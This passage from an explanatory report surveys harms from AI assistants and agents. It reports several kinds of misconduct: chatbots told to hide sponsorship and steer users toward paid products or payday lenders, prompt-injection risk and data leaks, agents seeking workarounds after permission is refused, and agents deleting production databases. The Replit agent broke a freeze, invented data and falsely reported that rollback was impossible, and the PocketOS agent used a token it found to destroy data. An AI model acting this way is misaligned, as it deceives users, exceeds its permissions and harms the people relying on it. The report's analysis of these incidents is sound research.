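They then tried a defence that any user could manage, asking the assistant for a neutral comparison table before its recommendation. The request is about 30 tokens (word fragments) long. It reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the open models, and from 53 per cent to zero for the two OpenAI models.

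This defence works well for flights, because a table makes the better choice obvious when two flights have similar schedules but one costs twice as much. Books have no equivalent figures to compare, and a persuasive chatbot could still fill a table with faint praise for the titles it wants to avoid. The user also has to think to ask, and most people in the book experiment did not suspect anything was wrong.

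The replication also tested assistants instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. When a user described being in financial distress, the two OpenAI models mentioned a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

Maier and colleagues counted these cases by searching for the lenders' names and similar phrases, so a warning against a lender would also count as a promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the resulting error at below 2 per cent. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because the error rate could be as high as about 10 per cent even if all 30 replies were classified correctly. The rates would still be very high after correcting for an error of that size.

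Measured concealment rates can depend heavily on how replies are judged. In the first attempt at the replication, a second model judged whether each reply had concealed the sponsorship. This judge could also see the first model's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", and it counted this as disclosure to the user. The measured concealment rate was 3 per cent, whereas the original experiments had implied about 96 per cent.

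### Ads that only an agent reads

The ads described so far reach a person directly or through a chatbot's recommendation. An agent can also encounter ads while using its tools. For example, if the consultant travelling to Lisbon asks her agent to find a hotel, the agent might query a travel service that earns commission on some results. She would see only the hotel the agent picks.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how common advertising is among services that offer tools to AI assistants through the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026, the researchers contacted 332,130 addresses of possible services, and 101,363 responded with a list of what they offered. Only 579 of these (0.57 per cent) showed evidence of advertising. In 226 cases, the researchers received ads in response to their own queries. These counts are minimums, since many services require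 a login and the researchers could not test every tool.

Of the few ads found, only 9.3 per cent carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 65 per cent of the links hid their destination. The ads also varied with the apparent intent of the query, so an agent asking to buy something received different links from one asking about the same subject in general. Most were affiliate links, which pay the service a commission if somebody buys. These links do not necessarily change which products the agent sees, so many of the ads may not have harmed the user.

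Labels could be more useful to agents than they were to the people choosing books. Pouryousef and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a "sponsored" label made agents less likely to select a product. But the agent's model may omit a label the service provides from its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching the label, the advertiser's name and the link's destination to each result as separate data, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model writes.

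### How much of the map's example exists

The persuasive chatbots in these experiments all followed instructions to help a sponsor. OpenAI's stated policy is that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and neither the August audit nor the experiments provide evidence that it breaks this rule. The experiments show that breaking it would be technically easy and that users would probably not notice. A company would only need to change the instructions its model receives, which users normally cannot see.

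Qiu and Mei describe four ways advertisers could influence an AI system's output. They could pay for a product to appear, change how the system frames a subject, redirect what the user does next, or gradually shape the user's preferences. Almost all the ads that companies have publicly documented are of the first kind. The book experiment provides good evidence that framing works too, at least for small purchases.

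The emotional part of the example is still largely hypothetical. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that exploited someone's grief or loneliness, or drew on a long history of private conversations. An assistant with that history might be much more persuasive than a chatbot recommending novels to someone it has never talked to before. It might also make people more suspicious, as the reaction after debriefing suggests.

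### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The company does not have to intend the harm.

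ChatGPT's ads, as OpenAI describes them, would not meet the first condition. According to the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate advertising that complies with the law is not in itself manipulative.

The chatbot that deliberately concealed its persuasion is a much better candidate for prohibition. About 14 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book with it than with the neutral chatbot. But they received an ebook worth a few dollars, which they valued about as much as other participants valued theirs. That is hard to call significant harm, so the clearest experimental demonstration of hidden manipulation would probably be legal under Article 5.

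With the payday loans, by contrast, harm is easier to show than manipulation. An expensive loan can seriously harm someone who is already in financial trouble, and a separate part of Article 5 bans exploiting a person's social or economic situation. That part also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. An assistant that only mentions a lender may be giving terrible advice without manipulating anyone. The case would be stronger if the assistant played on the user's panic or disparaged cheaper options, as the chatbots did with the other books.

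The map's example probably satisfies the condition about technique, because the agent manipulates its user's emotions and hides how it does so. Whether it is illegal depends on what the user buys, since a ruinous investment would count as significant harm but an unnecessary pair of shoes would not. A small loss repeated across millions of users is harder to classify. The Act refers to harm to a "group of persons" but does not specify whether many minor losses can add up to a significant one.

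Ordinary consumer law may be more useful for those smaller harms. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) prohibits misleading or aggressive selling that is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. It does not require significant harm, so it could apply to a chatbot that conceals who is paying for its recommendations.

Under either law, a regulator would still have to show what people would have chosen without the persuasion. The book experiment could show this because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random and had a neutral chatbot for comparison. Outsiders can use fake accounts to see which ads ChatGPT displays, but these accounts can't show how the ads affect what real users buy. The company that runs an assistant could much more easily run a randomized comparison on its users.

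## Individuals: personal agents and private data

A chatbot that shows ads has access to what its users type. A personal agent may also read their email, open their files and write to their friends. Private data can escape from such an agent in three ways. The company behind the AI or its partners can collect it, an outsider can extract it, or the agent can disclose it to the wrong person while doing what its user asked. There is evidence for all three, though much of it shows how easily data could escape rather than how often it has.

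### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a program called the gateway receives each message, adds the chat history and the tools the agent may use, and passes everything to a language model.

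According to OpenClaw's security documentation, the agent can run any command on the computer, read and write files, and use network services. If the user connects WhatsApp, it can message anyone. It also keeps transcripts of its sessions on disk. The documentation says there is no "perfectly secure" setup and recommends starting with the least access that works.

An agent with little access is not much use. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft a status update for a manager. To write it, the agent may look through the user's inbox, calendar, to-do list and notes. The calendar that shows which meetings took place may also show a medical appointment.

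By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval. The documentation describes this as intentional for an agent with a single trusted user. Version 2.0 added shared cloud sessions in August 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*), so that assumption may now fit less well.

### What providers and their partners collect

An agent running at home still sends whatever data its gateway assembles to the model's provider, unless the user also runs the model locally. That provider may be in another country.

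Some providers' websites then pass information on. In April 2026, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded what the browser sent and to whom (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026). Seventeen of the 20 shared information with at least one third party.

Three chatbots (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from the conversation, including the question and parts of the answer, to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay a visit. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifying number to advertising, analytics or social media companies. An address lets the recipient link other information to the same conversation. It does not reveal the text, but if it works for anyone who has it, the recipient could also open the conversation.

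Several chatbots also shared users' identities with other companies. Claude and Mistral sent names and email addresses to Intercom, a customer-support software company, as soon as the chat page loaded. SeaArt sent TikTok a scrambled version of the user's email address, which TikTok can match with the same scrambled address from other sites.

Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties. Gemini sent the page title, which contained words from the prompt, to an analytics service, but Google owns that service, which partly explains Gemini's result. Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, and none of them exposed the conversation or the user's identity to a third party in that mode.

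Jazlan and colleagues tested each chatbot with only one prompt, in a browser that does not block trackers by default. They studied websites, not agents, so their results don't show whether agents pass on the much larger amount of data they can access. The study does show that reading a privacy policy is not always enough to find out who receives your data. The policies of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn name some of the companies that receive data but leave out Clarity.

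### What outsiders can extract

In early 2026 the security company SecurityScorecard searched the internet for OpenClaw installations that strangers could reach. Its report, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, lists more than 40,000 found in the first 24 hours. Anyone who takes over one gains whatever access its agent has, which may include the owner's email.

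It is less clear how many of the exposed OpenClaw installations an intruder could have taken over. SecurityScorecard gives 35.4 per cent, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 63 per cent from the same research. SiliconANGLE (2026) also gives 63 per cent, but puts the number open to remote takeover at 12,812. That is about 32 per cent of the 40,214 installations that Infosecurity Magazine counted, so the 35.4 per cent figure fits the counts better. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, cites later reports of more than 500,000 reachable installations in late March, of which over 15,000 were directly exploitable. If those counts are comparable, the number of exploitable installations rose only slightly while the number of reachable ones rose more than tenfold.

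These figures count opportunities for theft rather than actual thefts. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the installations to earlier breaches, but that link does not show that OpenClaw caused those breaches.

An outsider can also attack a well-protected agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* repeats the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an agent is open to data theft if it has private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The agent that booked the trip to Lisbon had all three. Removing any one of them would block the theft but make the agent worse at booking trips. OpenClaw's documentation says that nobody has solved prompt injection. It suggests a compromise,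 in which a separate agent without tools reads untrusted pages and passes on a summary.

### The Moltbook leak

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and message one another. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is normally harmless because the database checks what each visitor may see, but Moltbook's database had no such checks.

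As a result, anyone could read 1.5 million access tokens, each of which would let a stranger post as somebody's agent. The database also held about 35,000 email addresses, most of them from people who had signed up for a planned product, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained working credentials for other services, such as keys to OpenAI accounts. (The 1.5 million agents turned out to have only about 17,000 human owners.)

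Strangers could edit posts on Moltbook as well as read them, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. Because agents read these posts, an attacker could have planted instructions for thousands of agents at once, and might have used those agents to reach data that was never on Moltbook.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January 2026, and the site closed the last gap a little over three hours later. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently. Wiz's account describes what outsiders could read and gives no evidence that criminals read it. The fault was an ordinary database mistake of a kind that long predates agents. But agents added to what it exposed, because somebody's agent had put the keys to an unrelated account in a message that it treated as private.

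### What agents disclose by themselves

An agent can also leak data with no intruder involved. Researchers usually study such leaks using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. In an example from *Loose Lips* (2026), a patient expects a doctor, but not a bank's loan officer, to see her medical data.

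Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each request had a recipient, some information the agent had to include and some it had to leave out. In one, the user wants to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items.

On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9 per cent of the scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. Rates ranged from 13.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the best at including the information it was supposed to include. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8 per cent of all scenarios but refused 41.9 per cent of the requests, so its rate among those it attempted was 32.4 per cent (0.188 ÷ (1 − 0.419)).

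Some of the leaks are debatable. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send "the remaining" items to Nora, who wanted a status update. The agent sent all twelve unfinished items, including ones about the vet and the dry-cleaner. A considerate human assistant would have left those out, but the agent more or less followed the instruction literally.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test in October, with newer models, 936 tasks and 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. It covered 12 combinations of model and agent software, three of which used OpenClaw. The table shows those three and the best and worst results overall.

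| Agent software | Model | Leaked on the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-6 Astra | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 5 | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K3 | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Claude Opus 5 leaked data 11 percentage points more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so a user can't judge an agent by its model alone. The kind of data mattered even more. Averaged over all 12 combinations, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of the credit-card details they should have protected and 29.4 per cent of the US social security numbers, but 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. They seem to recognise data that looks secret in any context but miss data that is private only because of who is asking.

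Neither study estimates how often agents leak in ordinary use. In both, the researchers used other AI agents to find tasks that produced leaks, and kept those tasks. Guo and colleagues also worded their requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that needs no further explanation. Goel and Gurevych advise readers to use their rates to compare agents. *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents built on somewhat older models, found violations in 16 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

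Simple measures can reduce this kind of leak. Goel and Gurevych told three models that, before writing anything, they should name the recipient and what would be appropriate for that person. Among the requests the models attempted, the average leak rate fell from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent. The share of responses that included everything necessary rose from 63.2 to 86.3 per cent. A separate filter that removed sensitive details afterwards worked much worse, because it had no information about the task and deleted things the recipient needed.

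### Why approval prompts protect poorly

As a safeguard, many commercial agents ask users for permission before acting. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that relying on these requests wears users down until they ignore warnings or grant too much access. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

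*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short script can look routine even though the script could do almost anything.

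More attentive users would still have a problem when an agent chains many actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in that action. Guo and colleagues recorded an example with GPT-6 Astra. Someone in human resources asked the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent opened the candidate's records, found a background check and included it in the update. Opening the records and writing to the manager were both reasonable, so a person approving one step at a time could agree to both and miss the leak, unless the last prompt displayed the full message and they read it.

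*Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents often look for another way to finish a task after a user refuses permission. This is helpful if the user objected only to sharing one file, but not if she objected to the task itself.

There is still a good case for prompts, because they are the last chance to stop an email or a payment that cannot be undone. A collection of mishaps also leaves out any that prompts prevented. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to use fewer prompts. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and the user decides only the rest. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether it can be undone, much like the limits Dayos set for its IT agent. This should help with tired users, but the update to the hiring manager might still pass as a routine internal email.

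The user can also approve the agent's whole plan once, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as one way to reduce fatigue. This lets her see how the steps fit together, but usually before the agent has opened the files and revealed that they include a background check.

### Money, autonomy and health

The map also lists financial harm, loss of autonomy and injury to health, but the evidence above relates to these much less directly than to privacy.

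Financial loss is the easiest harm to imagine. The Straits Times opinion piece *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) warns that an assistant that misunderstands its user could spend money or cancel a booking before the user notices. Moltbook came close to a real example, since a stranger with the key to someone's OpenAI account could run up charges on it. The sponsored-flight experiments measured how often models recommended the expensive ticket, but nobody in them lost money.

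Users can lose autonomy when an assistant steers what they want, as the bookselling chatbots did, or when an agent does things in their name that they did not choose. The practitioners' accounts of agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond the task are useful descriptions of the second problem, but they don't establish how common it is or whether people gradually stop making decisions for themselves.

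None of the leak experiments or internet scans measured harm to health. An agent could plausibly cause such harm by cancelling the wrong hospital appointment. This would be harder to trace than a leak, because investigators could find the cancellation in the agent's log but would need medical records to tell whether the delay made the patient worse.

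## Organisations: an agent deletes a company's data

An agent with access to a company's systems can harm everyone who relies on that company's records, whereas a personal agent that cancels the wrong appointment harms one patient. The map's example at this level is a malicious agent that deletes a company's production codebase. In the best-documented cases, however, the agents deleted data rather than code, and there is no sign that anyone intended the damage. Each agent was working on a task for the company whose data it destroyed.

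### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs software in response to plain-language requests, a practice programmers call vibe coding. Lemkin was delighted at first, and on 17 July he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used", according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of a news report from The Register.

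The next day Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and then found that it had deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing without permission, but Replit's software did not enforce it. The agent ran the commands that deleted the data after its database queries came back empty. Lemkin also recalled giving one warning eleven times in capital letters, though accounts differ on whether it concerned the freeze or the invented data.

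Afterwards the agent wrote that it had panicked and destroyed months of work in seconds, and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025). Its account is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model asked to explain its behaviour produces a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause. The account was also wrong about the months of work, since Lemkin had been building with Replit for about nine days. The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and by 19 July the data was back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

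Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and within days announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and give the agent access to Replit's documentation. It would also add a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The agent had already broken another freeze on 20 July.

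Under Replit's current rules, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure reach the live version when the customer publishes the app and approves them. A customer who deletes a whole database by mistake has seven days to ask for it back. These protections apply to databases that Replit manages. If an app uses another company's database, the customer presumably has to set the limits.

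### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database. Crane published an angry account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day, before the data was restored. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, confirmed the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

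The agent was working in the staging environment, a version of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. It needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account. The agent sent a single command, Railway's system accepted it, and the database was gone in nine seconds, along with the volume's backups.

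On Saturday morning the rental firms had customers arriving for cars and no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. These firms belong in the same row of the map as PocketOS, although only PocketOS had chosen to use an agent.

Railway also keeps off-site copies for events such as a data-centre failure. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, spoke to Crane on Sunday and had the data back within 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The outage was therefore long mostly because it took time to establish that a usable copy existed.

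| | Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could change | The app's only database, which held both test and live data | Everything in the company's Railway account, through a token the agent found |
| Confirmation before deleting | None; only a written instruction to change nothing | None; only written rules against destructive commands |
| Backups | Earlier versions on Replit, which the agent said did not exist | A three-month-old backup, and off-site copies that PocketOS could not see |
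| Time to recovery | About a day | About two days |

Both companies relied on written instructions. An instruction makes a model less likely to request a deletion, but it does not stop the surrounding software from carrying one out. An instruction can also fail to cover what the agent does. After the deletion, the PocketOS agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git manages versions of code, so the rule did not mention databases.

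### Limiting the damage from a mistake

Both agents used valid access, so measures against a malicious agent, such as keeping attackers out and detecting those that get in, would not have helped. The agents broke their instructions, and nobody at PocketOS intended the agent to use that token, but Replit's and Railway's systems treated both as authorised to delete what they deleted. The useful remedies therefore limit the damage a mistake can do.

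One of these is least privilege, the principle that each person or program should have only the access its task requires. If the PocketOS token had worked only for web addresses, the agent could not have deleted anything with it. Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but that Railway's setup process made the broadest one the easiest to create. They are partly talking about different limits, since Railway's narrower tokens restrict where a token works, such as one project or environment, while Crane wanted to restrict what it could do there. A token for the staging environment alone would probably have prevented the deletion, but one for a whole project that included the live database might not have.

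Companies can also separate test systems from live ones. SaaStr kept test and live data in one database, which Lemkin had not realised. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent left it as soon as it found a token that worked everywhere. Separation protects live data only if each system has its own credentials.

A third remedy is to make deletion reversible. In a "soft delete", the system marks data as deleted but does not erase it until a waiting period ends. Railway already had a 48-hour waiting period for deletions on its website, but not for deletions through its API, which programs and agents use. It extended the waiting period to the API within a week of the incident (Railway, 2026). A soft delete works even if nobody predicted the mistake, but somebody still has to notice it in time.

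Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Few companies delete live databases often, so owners are unlikely to start approving these requests without reading them.

### The case for blaming the engineers

Bad engineering is a reasonable explanation for both incidents. Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, written by someone who has built database tools for 15 years, calls the accidental deletion of a live database "the oldest story in the book". Engineers knew long before AI agents that they should not mix test and live data, leave a powerful password in a file or keep the only recent backup beside the original. The speed of the deletion isn't new either, since a person can also delete a database with one command.

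This objection is right about the remedies, which all predate agents, but less convincing about the risk. When an ordinary deployment script hits an unexpected error, it stops or repeats itself rather than searching the computer for a password and using it for a purpose nobody planned. The PocketOS token was a mistake that did no harm while only people and fixed scripts used it. An agent that improvises can find such mistakes and act on them, so a company that starts using one may be less safe even if it changes nothing else.

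Abdelwahab also says that a person who realises they have made a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Railway has an interest in blaming agents rather than its own API, but the Replit agent's false statement about the rollback fits this description.

Agents also let people build software without having learned the standard precautions. Replit markets its product to people who cannot program, and they are unlikely to ask how it stores test data, so safe default settings matter much more for them than good advice.

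### How often this happens

Nobody appears to have measured how often agents destroy their users' data, and the available studies count only reported incidents. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 incidents involving coding agents and found data loss in 31.1 per cent, security breaches in 18.5 per cent and direct financial loss in 48 cases. It rated nearly 60 per cent of the incidents as high or critical in severity. People seldom report trivial mistakes publicly, so this figure does not show that most agent mistakes are serious.

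*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40 per cent of the reported cases with a known outcome. SaaStr and PocketOS fared better. Reports continued in September 2026, when *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

To turn such counts into a rate, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Developers and hosting companies may have those figures, but incident databases do not. The number of reports could rise because agents are becoming more dangerous, because more people are using them, or because journalists have become more interested.

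Databases are better at showing what can go wrong and how. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026, and it separates harm that happened from harm that was only shown to be possible. The Replit deletion is in the first group. The second group includes a demonstration in which a specially written email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data, with no documented harm to any customer.

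Individual entries can mislead. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" but does not mention that Railway recovered the data, which the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page does. Researchers who work from public reports usually rely on accounts from whoever was involved. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which studied such reports about coding agents, discloses that an agent wrote one of them.

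Even the cause of a deletion can be disputed. In October 2026 the finished season of a Swedish television show was deleted and the backup failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites a newspaper's sources, who blame an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both explanations could be true if a person gave the agent more access than it needed.

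Other cases may never reach an incident database. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo reports that he or she asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and that the agent deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. The user later marked the request as solved, without any public reply from Railway.

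### Trade secrets and reputation

Soft deletes do not help a company whose agent reveals a trade secret, because a competitor cannot unlearn it. There is little public evidence of such losses. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites research by Glow Security on coding agents that leaked developers' screenshots to public pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A screenshot of an unreleased product could well contain a trade secret, but the leak alone does not show that a competitor used it.

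Reputational damage is easier to see but just as hard to measure, as none of the companies has published a figure for customers lost. Crane's post, which named Cursor and Railway, had more than 6.8 million views within five days. The suppliers took most of the public blame, although PocketOS also had to explain itself to clients who could not run their businesses. Crane told ABC News that PocketOS would continue to use AI every day.

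### What large companies disclose

SaaStr and PocketOS are small firms whose founders chose to publicise the incidents. Two studies from October 2026 examined what larger companies say publicly. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the annual reports and other documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the largest 100 companies, 32 per cent acknowledged none. The study estimates that the same is true of 62 per cent of the largest 1,000, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

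Five risks made up over half of all the acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. None of these covers an agent accidentally deleting its own company's data. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Several leading developers are missing from the sample because they had no publicly traded shares.

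In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. Most of these mentions are vague. Jaworski and Sutton call a disclosure substantive if it describes a specific mechanism along with concrete controls or targets, and only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports met that standard. They graded each report by its most common type of passage, so a report with one detailed paragraph among several generic ones would not count. About 16 per cent of the 2025 reports mentioned reputational or ethical risks from AI, though the model often sorted passages into such categories differently from a human.

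Only seven of the 9,821 reports described harm that AI had already caused. Serious harm may be rare, or companies may leave incidents out because they consider them too minor or prefer not to mention them. UK law requires companies to describe their principal risks, and an outage of a day or two at a large firm may not qualify. Annual reports alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They also would not have included either deletion, since neither SaaStr nor PocketOS is a listed company.

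## Nations: citizens' data and foreign AI providers

The map's example of national harm is agents on public digital infrastructure sending citizens' personal data to foreign companies to train AI. The closest real arrangement is a pilot that lets people in India shop in ChatGPT and pay through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's public payment system. In the pilot, OpenAI gets most of the revealing data directly from users, who type it into ChatGPT, rather than from UPI. India requires companies to store payment data inside the country, but it has no such rule for what people tell an AI assistant before they pay.

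### Buying groceries through ChatGPT

UPI lets people pay from their bank accounts with a phone app. It handled a record 24.51 billion transactions in August 2026, according to official figures cited in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026). The payments company Razorpay (2025) announced the ChatGPT pilot on 9 October 2025, together with OpenAI and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI. Razorpay's banking partners are Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank, and the online grocer BigBasket is one of the first shops to take part.

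UPI normally requires a PIN for every payment, which would stop an agent from paying by itself. The pilot avoids this with two UPI features. One is Reserve Pay, which lets the user set aside a sum that a particular shop can then draw on for several payments. Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* gives a standard limit of ₹10,000 (about $105) for up to 90 days.

UPI Circle lets an account holder authorize someone else to pay from the account. NPCI introduced it in 2024 for people who rely on cash because they do not manage their own money, and extended it to devices and software in October 2025. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a law firm's summary of the new rules, gives limits of ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month for each device. The payments can go only to merchants in India.

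Razorpay's example is a user who asks ChatGPT to order ingredients for a Thai-style vegetable curry for four. With Reserve Pay, the purchase would go roughly like this:

| Step | What passes | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving money | The amount, the shop and the user's PIN | The user's UPI app and bank |
| Asking | The request, in the user's own words | OpenAI |
| Choosing | A catalogue search, then products and prices | BigBasket, then OpenAI |
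| Ordering | The confirmed basket and, presumably, a delivery address | BigBasket and Razorpay |
| Paying | The amount and a token that identifies the reserved money | Razorpay, the banks and NPCI |
| Tracking | The status of the order | The user, probably through OpenAI |

The table is partly inference, because the companies have not published a full account of the data they exchange. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the equivalent process for cards. OpenAI sends the payment company the card details, a spending limit, the shop's identity and fraud scores, and receives a token that works for one purchase. That version accepts only cards, so the UPI pilot may work differently. Reserve Pay should let OpenAI handle less financial data, since spending money that the bank has already set aside requires neither a card number nor a PIN.

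OpenAI would still know what the user bought, and often why. Razorpay also imagines a user who says "Order my usual groceries", which requires somebody to keep a record of past orders. The shop or the assistant could keep it, and that choice affects which country the record is stored in.

### Where the project stands

At the launch, Razorpay said the partners would move from a private test to full production over the following months. In February 2026, it began a similar pilot on Anthropic's Claude with the delivery companies Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto, again for a limited number of users (Das, 2026, *Razorpay, NPCI launch Agentic Payments on Anthropic's Claude*). Razorpay's undated product page, *Agentic Payments*, describes payments inside AI assistants as "Live in Beta" and lists Reserve Pay as available and UPI Circle as coming soon. There appears to have been no general launch on ChatGPT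 by early December 2026.

NPCI's larger plan, the Unified Agent Protocol, would give all agents a common way to register, prove their identity and pay over UPI. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) reports that agents could make small payments without approval for each one. NPCI planned to launch the protocol on 10 September 2026 but told the industry late the night before that it was on hold, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The protocol needs clearance from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, and NPCI expected to work on it for a few more months before asking again.

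The reported concerns were user protection, liability when agents go wrong, and the lack of guidelines for payments that no human starts. They did not include data leaving the country.

### What the payment rule covers

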